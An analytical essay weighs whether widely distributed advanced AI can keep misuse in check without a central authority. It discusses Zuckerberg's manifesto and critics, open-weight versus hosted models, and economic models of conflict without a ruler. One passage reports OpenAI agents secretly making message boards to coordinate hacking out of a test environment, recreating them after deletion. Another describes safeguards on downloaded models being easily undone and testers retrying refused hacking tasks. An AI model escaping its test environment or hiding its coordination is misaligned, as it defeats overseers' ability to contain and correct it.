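# Can widely distributed advanced AI keep misuse in check without a central authority?

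## What the claim says and what a balance would have to do

Advanced AI systems write software, find security flaws, help design drugs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A hospital can use one to protect its records, and a gang can use the same one to break in and hold those records for ransom. People disagree about who should have such systems. Some want a central controller, a single body that decides who may use advanced AI and enforces that decision on everyone. Others expect spreading AI widely to be safer. They hope for a distributed balance, a state in which many separate holders of AI keep one another's harmful acts rare or limited, with no single body in charge.

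The claim is that if nearly everyone has powerful AI, the many who mean no harm will use theirs to check the few who do, so nobody needs central control over access. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay against licensing AI models, Howard (2023) based this claim on the observation that "most people are not Bad Guys". That is true, but it doesn't settle much. Burglaries happen even though most people are not burglars. The honest majority needs some way to turn its numbers into protection.

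### Three ways to check an attacker

Denial means checking an attacker by making the attack fail, as a shopkeeper does by locking razor blades in a glass cabinet. With AI, it mostly means finding flaws in software and patching them before anyone exploits them. Denial is the core of d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's programme of speeding up defensive technology that is open to everyone. It works even if the defender never learns who the attacker is or what he wants. Its weak point is cost, because the attacker chooses the target and the defender has to protect everything he might choose. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack, and it differs a good deal from one kind of attack to another.

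The shopkeeper can also put up a camera and prosecute anyone it records stealing. This is deterrence, which relies on the threat of later punishment. It requires attribution (finding out who carried out an attack), somebody able to punish the attacker, and an attacker who cares about being punished. The threat deters a teenager stealing razor blades, but not a man who expects to die in his own attack or one who is sure that nobody will trace him.

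Or the staff and a few customers see the thief heading for the exit and block the door. Here people detect an attack that has already begun and act together to stop it before it does much damage. With AI, several companies might spot the same intruder, share the traces he left and shut his accounts the same afternoon. Speed and willingness to act matter most, but each customer would rather somebody else blocked the door. Economists call it free riding when people leave others to provide protection that they also enjoy.

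Wider access to AI helps defenders, because more people can look for flaws, trace culprits and raise the alarm, but it also adds attackers. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the means. If a thousand people have a technology, probably none of them would attempt it, but if a billion people have it, about a thousand would. So even if good people far outnumber bad, the claim holds only if the defence keeps working as both groups grow.

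### Which danger the balance is against

In writing about AI, the diplomatic phrase "balance of power" covers several different fears. One is misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause serious harm. Another is domination, in which a government or company with far better AI than anyone else can impose its will on everyone else. A third is that an AI system will pursue something neither its maker nor its user asked for, so that no person is deliberately causing the harm.

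Here, a distributed balance mainly means a balance against misuse. Domination matters to the argument because most advocates want distribution in order to prevent it. Howard feared that licensing would leave a few firms with the full models and everyone else with a restricted service, and that those firms might become stronger than any state.

A remedy for one danger can worsen another. A controller strong enough to stop all misuse could itself dominate everyone else. Giving everyone the most capable models avoids creating such a controller but also equips criminal gangs. A population that polices human criminals very well may still be helpless if AI systems stop taking orders. Developers already treat some of these problems separately. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for the company's GPT-6 Astra model, distinguishes malicious users from unauthorised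 actions by the model itself. Evidence that a balance works against an overly powerful company is therefore not yet evidence that it works against a poisoner, though people often argue as if it were.

### No state, no gatekeeper, or several gatekeepers

A society can lack a central authority to different degrees. In the most extreme version there is no state, and people rely on themselves, their neighbours and whatever associations they form. A milder version keeps the state, with its police, courts and armies, but lets anyone have AI and relies on the law to deal with what they do with it. In a still milder version, several companies or governments each decide who may use their own models, and anyone refused by one can try another.

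Most advocates would keep ordinary states but have no gatekeeper for AI. Howard wanted the law to regulate harmful uses through liability, as it does with other general-purpose tools, and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also keeps police and government in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. But he wants several leading laboratories to check one another as well, which is closer to having competing gatekeepers.

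The amount of central authority in a community affects how much its example is worth as evidence. A community that keeps violence down without any state has passed a harder test than the advocates set themselves. But if the community has a police station, ordinary members may have contributed little to the result.

### Stable and fragile balances

A balance is stable if harm returns to a low level after a shock, so a quiet year does not show whether it will last. The shock may be a new weapon, such as an attack for which no patch exists yet, or a new entrant, such as a group that has just gained access to capable AI. It may also be a defection, when a company or state that used to help the others keeps its best systems to itself or turns on them.

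A toy calculation shows the difference. Suppose each successful attack leads on average to *k* further successful attacks, because others copy it or because it weakens the defences. With *k* = 0.5, a shock that causes 10 attacks leads to 5 more, then 2.5, and so on. The attacks die out after a total of 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. With *k* = 1.2, the same 10 attacks lead to 12, then 14.4, and the attacks keep increasing until something outside the system stops them. The two worlds could look equally peaceful before the shock, so a long peaceful record is weak evidence of stability unless it includes some serious shocks.

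How many attacks defenders can safely let through depends on the most harm a single attack could do. If a thousand people a year attempt an attack and defenders stop 99% of them, ten succeed. Ten cases of card fraud would be tolerable, but even one engineered pandemic would not be, and punishing the attacker afterwards would be of little use.

### Hosted access and open weights

"Nearly everyone has AI" can mean that people have hosted access to a model or that they have its weights, the numbers set during long and expensive training that determine how it behaves. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send in requests and receive answers. With open weights, anyone can download the numbers, run the model privately and alter it. The usual definition of open source also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source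 AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement, so users can alter these models but can't rebuild them.

A balance depends most on whether anyone can take the AI away again. Whoever hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up those options on release. A downloaded copy may still refuse harmful requests because its developer trained it to, but users can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers just tried again a few times. Licences are not much of a barrier either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel,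 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence forbade it.

Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also adds filters around the model and can cut off a user by suspending their account, which nobody can do to someone running a copy on a private machine.

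Hosted access for billions of people therefore still leaves a gatekeeper, or several if the hosts compete. Only open weights remove the gatekeeper, and they arrive late because the frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by taking an open model's score on a broad index and finding the first day a public closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

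The delay looks somewhat longer in computer attack and defence. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry reached a similar figure for Epoch AI using a different measure, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All these estimates measure the delay from public releases. Laboratories may have had equally strong private models earlier, so the delay behind the true frontier could be longer.

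A lag of some months helps defenders with hosted access, because they can use the better model to look for flaws before open-weight models, which have weaker safeguards, catch up. It also means that a few companies, and whoever they favour, always have better AI than everyone else. The United States has not banned open-weight models. Mozilla records that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly left out open ones.

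### The argument of 2015

The claim entered public debate when OpenAI was founded in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills, "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced this wording on the day of the announcement, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the day after. The copy on OpenAI's website now reads "as possible", without "safely". The original sentence made safety a limit on distribution, so even the founders did not promise to release everything.

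The journalist Steven Levy asked the co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether they would be empowering some "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that humanity contains its bad elements because most humans are good, and that he likewise thought it likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He worried more about a single AI vastly stronger than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into Dr. Evil's hands.

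Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quoted that exchange in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and disagreed. He opened with a fable in which well-meaning elites fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T car parts and post the instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are gone. The balance in the story is so fragile that one owner's mistake can end it, without any malice.

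Instead of Dr. Evil, Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who does not bother. If Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on first, so the most careless person in the world decides when the AI is first used. Alexander added that distribution would be pointless in a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to superhuman ability within weeks or months, because people would have almost no time to use their AIs against one another before losing control of them. He accepted that OpenAI's plan makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, because there would then be many roughly equal systems and the main concern would be who owns them. Even then, he thought domination was a lesser worry, since governments break up companies that grow too strong.

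The exchange barely addressed the claim about misuse. Altman drew an analogy with human society but gave no reason to think that the balance between attack and defence would be the same with AI as it is among people. Alexander mostly set misuse aside because he thought that anyone keeping control of a superhuman AI would already be a better outcome than he expected. His objection concerns AI systems that serve nobody. Bostrom (2017) gave the question a longer academic treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* and concluded that more openness would be mostly beneficial in the short term, with complex effects later.

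OpenAI itself moved away from openness. In an email quoted by Willison (2024), its co-founder Ilya Sutskever accepted the worry about hard takeoff. He wrote that an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could build an unsafe AI from shared work, so as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". In 2019 the company adopted a "capped profit" structure and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. By 2023 Musk, who had left, was complaining that his open counterweight to Google had become a closed company effectively controlled by Microsoft, but Altman disputed this (Fortune, 2023). After GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI released no open-weight language model until August 2025, when it released two. The smaller could run on a laptop, according to Jackson (2025) in *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019*.

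In September 2026 the company gave the public hosted access to GPT-6 Astra but held back the model's strongest hacking abilities. It gave full access to those abilities first to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies in a vetted programme (Fortune, 2026). Only days earlier, Altman had warned in an interview against a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

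## The published arguments and the replies to them

Since 2015, the case for a distributed balance has grown from a remark in an interview into long essays with policy proposals. An essay shows which steps its conclusion depends on, so other people can check them, but it can't show how the world will go, because its author chooses the examples. The best-known essay, Mark Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone*, leaves much to check because it has more than 6,500 words and no citations, according to Illingworth's (2026) count in *Meta Says The Future of AI Is For Everyone (It Isn't)*.

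### Superintelligence for everyone

When Meta published the essay on 10 August 2026, it also released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and promised those of a version of its Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg had sounded more guarded a year earlier, and Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (2025) took the quoted phrase as a sign that the company might release less. He now wants every person to have an agent built on superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, and expects safety to come from a balance of power among its many owners.

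Zuckerberg's first example is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, the advantage would cancel out and justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money.

The example of two superintelligent lawyers works largely because there is a court. A lawsuit has two known parties, fixed rules and a judge whose ruling the state enforces. Without the judge, the lawyers would have nobody to persuade. The victim of an AI attack may not know who the attacker is, or that there is one, until the damage has happened.

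The AI lawyers would also have to be about equally good. Zuckerberg plans a free service for billions of people and an auction for extra computing power. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* replies that a large law firm could then run a more capable agent than the individual facing it in court. So his pricing plan could bring back the inequality the example is supposed to remove.

He argues the same way about computer security. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, the AI would harden and update all systems, leaving them safer than they are now. Here there is no judge, and several steps must be completed in order before an attacker arrives. Defenders must find the flaws that attackers would find, somebody must write a patch, and the owner of every machine must install it, including owners who haven't thought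 about their machines in years.

Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. That would meet these conditions, but his prediction barely covers the years before then. He seems to accept this, since he also wants AI companies to help the government harden critical systems before the public gets each new model. The prediction can at least be checked against evidence, because if he is right, successful break-ins per machine should eventually fall as capable models spread.

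Both examples rest on the principle that people and institutions with competing interests naturally check one another. Zuckerberg's model is western democracy, but the checks in a democracy also depend on a constitution that gives the legislature power over the president, and on courts that settle their disputes. Competition gives people a reason to stop some harms but not others. A company gains from exposing a rival's dangerous product, but it gains much less from paying to protect strangers from a poisoner, so it is tempted to let others pay. Anyone applying the principle to misuse therefore has to explain who pays for defence, and Zuckerberg's answer is mostly the state and the leading laboratories.

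His boldest claim is that if billions of people are using and scrutinising AI agents that handle their private affairs, alignment with individuals' interests must already have succeeded, and that this should be enough for the balance to work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to. He reasons that people won't hand their private affairs to an agent they distrust, and that they won't trust one that acts against them.

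These premises imply only that the agents must seem trustworthy to their users. Billions of people also adopted Facebook and Instagram, yet Tech Policy Press notes that a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users, which led to a $375 million penalty. Days before the essay appeared, a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million to address harms from its products. Users also can't see every failure. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton points to OpenAI agents that set up secret message boards to coordinate their hacking out of a test environment, and made new ones when the company deleted them. A customer chatting with one of OpenAI's products could not have noticed this.

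Alignment in Zuckerberg's sense could succeed completely without reducing the danger of misuse, because an agent that served its user perfectly would also serve a poisoner perfectly. Zuckerberg does allow for legal and safety boundaries on what agents will do, but someone has to set those boundaries and build them in. With hosted access, the company does this.

### What Zuckerberg would keep in few hands

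Despite the essay's title, his answer to misuse gives some holders of AI much more than others:

- Defenders such as the police and the military would have more computing power than criminals, and in some cases better models.
- The government would receive intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, along with engineers to help it patch critical systems.
- Laboratories would help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems.
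- In biology and chemistry, laboratories would keep working to make their models less dangerous, and the government would limit the production and distribution of harmful physical materials.
- The United States would keep its export controls on advanced chips, to slow foreign laboratories.
- Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them.

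Zuckerberg uses "balance of power" for two different arrangements. He relies on rough equality to guard against domination, with many agents and several laboratories that can check one another. To guard against misuse, he relies on the defenders being stronger, and he writes that society must make sure they always are. Wanting stronger defenders is reasonable, and policing already works this way, but it is very different from honest citizens holding criminals in check with the same tools.

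Two of his proposals also conflict. He wants laboratories to help find people who misuse AI, but he promises a fully private mode in which not even Meta can see what someone asks an agent to do. A model in private mode could still refuse a request, but Meta couldn't notice that the same customer had tried forty versions of it, and it would have nothing to give the police.

Zuckerberg's view of competition between countries is also awkward for his argument. He writes that rivals copy innovations within months, but that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". The best open-weight model trails the closed ones by about three months, so by his own measure people who rely on open weights are always behind by a margin that matters.

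He treats biology differently because he expects physical materials to be easier to control than knowledge. He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so on a scale that mattered, perhaps because it isn't profitable. If harmful cases start to appear, he would adjust the strategy. Newton objects that this approach doesn't help with a harm too large to learn from, such as an engineered pandemic. The objection seems right, since waiting for examples is a sound policy only when the first one is likely to be small.

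### Howard's history and Buterin's open defence

Howard had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier in his essay against licensing. He expected the gap between the licensed few and everyone else to grow, because those with the full model could retrain it, study how it works and use it to build the next one faster. Anyone who cared about money or power would then try to get the weights, through bribery, blackmail or theft if necessary. He wrote that large differences in power have historically led to violence and to the subservience of whole societies. He contrasted this with the Enlightenment, when thinkers asked what would happen if everyone got an education and the vote.

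This is a good historical argument against domination. It applies less to misuse, because a vote doesn't give each voter the means to kill thousands of people. Howard's forecast has a mixed record. The United States never adopted the licensing he feared, but the most capable models are closed anyway because their makers prefer to sell access. Open models have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier, and the lag in hacking ability has been shrinking, when his feedback loop should have lengthened it.

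Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, takes the danger from small attackers more seriously than either of them. He introduced d/acc in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, where the "d" stands for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. The programme aims to speed up technologies that make people harder to hurt without giving anyone much power to hurt others, such as air filters, vaccines, early detection of disease, secure software and tools for checking information. Clean indoor air, for example, helps protect a town against a pathogen no matter who made the pathogen, and the town doesn't have to obey anyone to keep that protection.

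In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Buterin applied the idea to governments, companies and mobs, all of which he thinks people are right to fear when they grow too strong. He worries that economies of scale favour the largest actors more than they used to. Much modern technology also lets people use a product without being able to change it or learn how it works. His remedy is to spread know-how. The European Union's common charger rule does this a little, as do bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. So do copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to share the modified code.

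Buterin accepts the objection that spreading technology also spreads the ability to cause a catastrophe. He answers that if open defence gives everyone good protection, fear of attack is no longer a reason to concentrate power, so a world with many strong actors becomes safer. This argument is more careful than Zuckerberg's because it makes the safety of distribution depend on defences that people can build and test. It also requires defences such as air filters to be in place before a home-made pathogen appears.

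Mandatory sharing also depends on a strong central actor, a state that can force the world's largest companies to share their technology, though its power over AI would be narrower than a controller's. Buterin, one of decentralisation's best-known advocates, went further in January 2025 and described an emergency brake in case legal liability proved too weak. Large AI machines would run only if three international bodies signed a permission every week, and the permission would cover all of the machines or none. He hoped this could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Because the signatories could not favour anyone, the brake would be much less useful to a would-be tyrant, but it would still be a single point of control.

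Most of these writers have a stake in the debate. Meta earns its money from advertising ($59.36 billion in one quarter, according to PPC Land), and Platformer notes that Zuckerberg's proposals on data centres, training data and chip exports all suit the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that Meta has also struggled to keep up with its closed rivals, and a company that is behind loses less by giving models away. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of those rivals. Buterin holds much of his wealth in Ethereum's currency, and Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build their own models.

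These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't make the arguments wrong. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked to destroy Meta's business of collecting user data, called Zuckerberg's manifesto ridiculous and self-serving. It still agreed with him that open-source AI is vital for keeping oligarchs from controlling everything.

### Billions of players

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, compared Zuckerberg's plan to giving 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping the good people outshoot the bad. His Open Forum article, *Balance of terror*, answered an earlier Wall Street Journal op-ed. That op-ed already described the balance of power as the foundation of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*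 (2026).

Wroe doubts that a stable balance exists. Strategists spent whole careers on keeping the peace between two nuclear powers, and this game would have billions of players. That is a serious problem for deterrence but less so for denial. A patched server resists a thousand attackers as well as it resists one if they all rely on the flaw that was patched, and its owner doesn't need to reach an understanding with any of them. People already live among billions of others who own kitchen knives and cars. More players do increase the danger, but it depends mainly on how much damage each one can do.

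His argument about the transition is stronger. Even if wide access would eventually make everyone safer, a period of "carnage" might come first and wreck the future that Zuckerberg promises. Zuckerberg's reply, in effect, is to harden critical systems early, which would help a power grid more than a small clinic. Delaying American releases would give the clinic more time, but Zuckerberg resists this because he thinks even a month's delay could let foreign models race ahead.

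Wroe adds that if biology needs an exception, the strategy can't be very reliable for cyberattacks either. That doesn't follow, because the strategy may fail in biology for reasons that don't apply to software. A company can patch software within hours and restore a machine from a backup, but nobody can do either to a human body. The exception does show that "distribute it widely" isn't a general rule, and that somebody has to decide where it stops applying.

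Wroe prefers regulation by accountable, elected governments, with cautious releases that let defenders keep up. An article in Tech Policy Press also calls binding regulation a more effective check than the ones Zuckerberg offers, and accuses Meta of helping to keep Washington from passing any. Wroe thinks Zuckerberg is arguing against a position nobody holds, that governments should have unlimited AI while everyone else has none, though some people come close to proposing it.

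### One weapon without a defence

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* is a forum post that proposes something close to a concentration of power in the United States and China. The two countries would get superintelligence first, agree to stop anyone else from acquiring its dangerous abilities, and let the public use a filtered version. The post argues for this because some weapons may be cheap to make and almost impossible to defend against. Its candidates are a misaligned superintelligence and mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which existing immune defences might fail to recognise. If even one such weapon exists, good defences against all the others won't be enough. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a more general form of the same worry.

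If AI makes ten new mass-casualty weapons possible, and each has an independent 95% chance of having a workable defence, the probability that all ten can be stopped is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one can't be stopped, even though defenders do very well on average. The author would therefore rather stop people from getting the weapons at all.

The post's argument about cost is weaker. The post claims that as threats and actors multiply, spending on defence must grow exponentially while spending on attack grows linearly. But if each new threat needs its own defence, defending against ten threats costs about ten times as much as defending against one, which is also linear growth. Defence spending would grow exponentially only if defenders had to prepare separately for every combination of threats, and ten threats make 1,023 combinations. The post does describe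 an attacker who overwhelms a country with two pandemics at once, but hospitals don't need a separate plan for each pair of viruses. Better air filtration works against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has designed yet, so defending against one more may cost almost nothing extra.

Buterin and the author mainly disagree about whether a few broad defences would cover most of what attackers could invent. Buterin is betting that they would. The author replies that monitoring and antibiotics might handle an ordinary outbreak and then fail against mirror life. Neither can prove their view in an essay. Biologists can test particular defences against particular threats, but they can't test a defence against a weapon that nobody has thought of.

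A commenter on the post draws the opposite conclusion, that cheap weapons that favour attack are a good thing. The commenter argues that rulers have exploited people whenever they could do so safely, and that economic usefulness never protected anyone, since slaves were useful too. In this view, ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and they will keep it only if they can still threaten the powerful. The commenter can't imagine any weapon with which a terrorist cell could defeat an army, apart from a superintelligence that would already have killed everyone.

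The post's author hoped that a few altruists among the powerful would look after everyone else, since this would require very little of them. The commenter rightly finds this unconvincing, because some people want power over others more than they want to be kind. But the reply deals with domination, while the post is mostly about misuse. A pathogen released by a small group could be a disaster without defeating an army, and it would kill the weak as readily as the powerful. A threat can discipline a ruler if its holders can aim it and can hold back. The more indiscriminate the weapon, and the more people have it, the less it resembles the peasant's gun in the commenter's example. Historians can at least examine whether firearms had the political effect that the commenter describes.

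### Surveillance on both sides

Seth Herd raised a different objection in August 2026 in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). He argues that earlier balances of power held partly because the means of power changed slowly. A rifle gives its owner a small and fixed amount of power, but he writes that an advanced AI is "like a gun that can turn into a nuke", because its owner can ask it to invent new weapons or build a better AI. Herd argues that when the players' abilities keep changing, no arrangement has time to settle, and whoever strikes first may win outright.

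To keep such a world safe, somebody would have to stop people from secretly making superweapons or more powerful AI. As computers and factories become smaller and more efficient, this work could be done in a basement or under the sea, so inspectors would have to watch almost every place where people compute or manufacture things. Whoever ran the inspections would know everything and be able to stop anyone. That would make them a central authority, and a more intrusive one than a company that checks its customers.

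Howard had used nearly the same argument against central control. Computer files are easy to copy, and he thought that people could train large models together on ordinary gaming machines, so a government would have to monitor personal computers to enforce limits on AI development. Howard and Herd therefore both expect mass surveillance, Howard under central control and Herd under wide distribution. They could both be right if dangerous AI became cheap enough to build at home. How soon that might happen depends partly on hardware, and for now the trend is away from home computers. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI is moving into ever larger data centres, the reverse of what happened to computers after the 1970s. Large data centres are easy to find, so an inspector could monitor them without monitoring everyone.

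Herd suggests that many parties might run the monitoring together, using encryption to keep people's activities private and AI systems that answer a security question without revealing anything else. Everyone could verify how those systems worked. If this were practical, it would answer his own objection, because nobody would hold all the information. Nobody has built such a system at anything like this scale. The parties would also need an agreed way to act when it found someone making a weapon, and enforcement is harder to share than detection.

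Herd also limits his claim to AI that could threaten humanity's existence by taking over, inventing superweapons or quickly creating AI that could do so. He thinks that wide distribution of today's open-weight models probably makes the world safer. He also excludes models that are dangerous only in what he calls mundane ways, which for him include helping with engineered bioweapons. Herd and Zuckerberg could therefore agree about the next open release but disagree completely about one a few years later. Zuckerberg concedes that a self-improving AI running on a fraction of the world's computers might outstrip everyone else combined.

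### Access to a system and control over it

Ben Goertzel, who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, objected to Zuckerberg's plan the same day in a post called *Zuck's Version of "The Future is for Everyone" Has a Few Small Issues…*, which Shimabukuro quotes and summarises. Goertzel argues that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers and under Meta's licences, an arrangement he called "home ownership in a company town", people gain access but Meta keeps the power.

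The company could change every agent's behaviour overnight, or raise the price. It could also favour one group of users over another, and users could do little about it, even if they were evenly matched with one another. Tech Policy Press calls personalised agents an illusion of decentralisation for the same reason. Zuckerberg could reply that his company is releasing some weights, that he wants several laboratories with different values, and that he has given his directors a say over releases. Open weights are his best reply, but they cover only the models that Meta chooses to release, and running the larger ones takes hardware that most people don't have.

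Goertzel has an alternative to promote. He runs SingularityNET and helped found the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the alliance plans a network of community-owned computers coordinated through digital tokens.

Goertzel's objection is strong if the worry is domination, but the risk of misuse is a reason for Meta to keep control over the agents. If it gave up that control, as he would like, it could no longer cut off a criminal, and Wroe's fears would become more realistic. Under Zuckerberg's plan, Meta keeps enough control to worry Goertzel but gives up enough, through the open models and the private mode, to worry Wroe.

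Goertzel has also questioned whether the malicious minority is fixed. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Zuckerberg did not join them (Yank-Jacobs, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*). Goertzel, who was suspicious of the call, argued in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) that people, companies and nations fall into harmful behaviour under pressure, especially when they fight over scarce resources, and that the aim can't simply be to get AI into the right hands. If so, the honest majority can't plan around a fixed number of bad actors, because a frightened government or a company close to bankruptcy might become one.

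### Which steps evidence can test

Several of the disputed steps are claims about facts, and for these it is possible to say in advance what would count against them.

| Step in the argument | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Wide access to AI hardens software faster than it helps intruders | Successful break-ins per machine keep rising after strong models spread, especially at small organisations |
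| People adopt only agents that serve their interests | Popular agents turn out to deceive their users or harm outsiders, and people go on using them |
| Defenders have more computing power than attackers | The hospitals and towns that criminals attack can't afford the AI that the criminals use |
| Controls on physical materials are enough in biology | Testers obtain dangerous materials from suppliers despite the controls |
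| A few broad defences cover most new weapons | Defences that work in trials fail when the testers design a new threat |
| The ability to threaten rulers protects ordinary people | Populations with more weapons are no freer than similar populations with fewer |

Good results on every row would not rule out the forum author's undefendable weapon. A list of weapons that people have stopped can't show that such a weapon is impossible, and a year without a catastrophe is better evidence about that year's technology than about the next year's. But almost any future technology might include such a weapon, so without some estimate of how likely that is, the author's argument would justify a permanent monopoly on practically anything.

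People would also have to decide how much risk of tyranny they would accept to avoid a given risk of catastrophe, and evidence can only help them estimate those risks. Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10% if one of the people most likely to control advanced AI gets absolute power, though he stresses that he is very unsure. He gives no matching figure for a world in which many people have advanced AI, so even readers who accept his estimate can't tell from it which situation is worse.

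## Models of conflict without a ruler

Zuckerberg and Wroe disagree about whether many well-armed parties would coexist peacefully or fight until one of them won. Economists have built models of a similar situation, in which people produce things, take them from one another and have no police to call. Every assumption in a model has to be written down, so a reader can change one and see whether peace still holds, though the model can't predict what people with AI will do.

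### Producing and fighting

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) used the word anarchy for any system where rivals take resources and guard them by their own efforts, with nobody over them to make rules. His examples included rival states, Chicago gangs during Prohibition and elephant seals fighting over females. He thought such a system could be orderly, because each party weighs what it gains by fighting against what it gives up by not producing. It can also break down into hierarchy, in which somebody ends up in charge, or into what he called amorphy, in which nobody holds anything long enough to defend it, like fish feeding in the open sea.

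Suppose *N* parties share a fixed stock of resources, such as farmland. Each uses part of its land to grow food and part to support fighters, and the fighting decides how much land each holds afterwards. A contest success function is a formula giving each side's share, or its chance of winning, from the effort each puts into fighting. The common version, which *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) sets out for two contenders, raises each side's effort *F* to a power and divides by the total:

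share of party *i* = *F*ᵢᵐ / (*F*₁ᵐ + … + *F*ₙᵐ)

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of fighting. The higher it is, the more land a party gains from a given lead in effort. If one of two parties puts in twice the effort of the other, it gets 59% of the land when *m* is 0.5, 67% when *m* is 1 and 89% when *m* is 3.

Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if two conditions hold. Fighting must be indecisive enough that extra effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and every party's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive.

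In this set-up, "low enough" means below 1, because the land a party wins in one round supports its fighters in the next. If two parties devote the same fraction of their land to fighting and *m* = 0.5, a 4 to 1 lead in land falls to 2 to 1 after one round and 1.4 to 1 after two, and it keeps shrinking. If *m* = 1.2, a 2 to 1 lead grows to 2.3 to 1 after one round, 2.7 to 1 after two and more than 70 to 1 after ten.

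A low *m* doesn't make the peace cheap. Let *f* be the fraction of its land that each party devotes to fighting, so that its income is its land multiplied by (1 − *f*). Once the shares have settled, a party's land is proportional to *f* raised to the power *m*/(1 − *m*), since more land supports more fighters, who win more land. The party stops adding fighters when the next one would cost as much in lost food as it gains in land. For identical parties, this happens when

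1/(1 − *f*) = [*m*/(1 − *m*)] × (1 − 1/*N*)/*f*, which gives *f* = *m*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *m*).

Each party's income is then the whole stock multiplied by (1 − *m*)/(*N* − *m*). With a stock of 100 units, the results are:

| Decisiveness *m* | Parties *N* | Spent on fighting | Income of each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 47% | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 82% | 9.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 89% | 1.1 |

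If each party needs 5 units to survive, ten parties can barely coexist when *m* is 0.5 and can't coexist when *m* is 0.9, even though *m* is still below 1.

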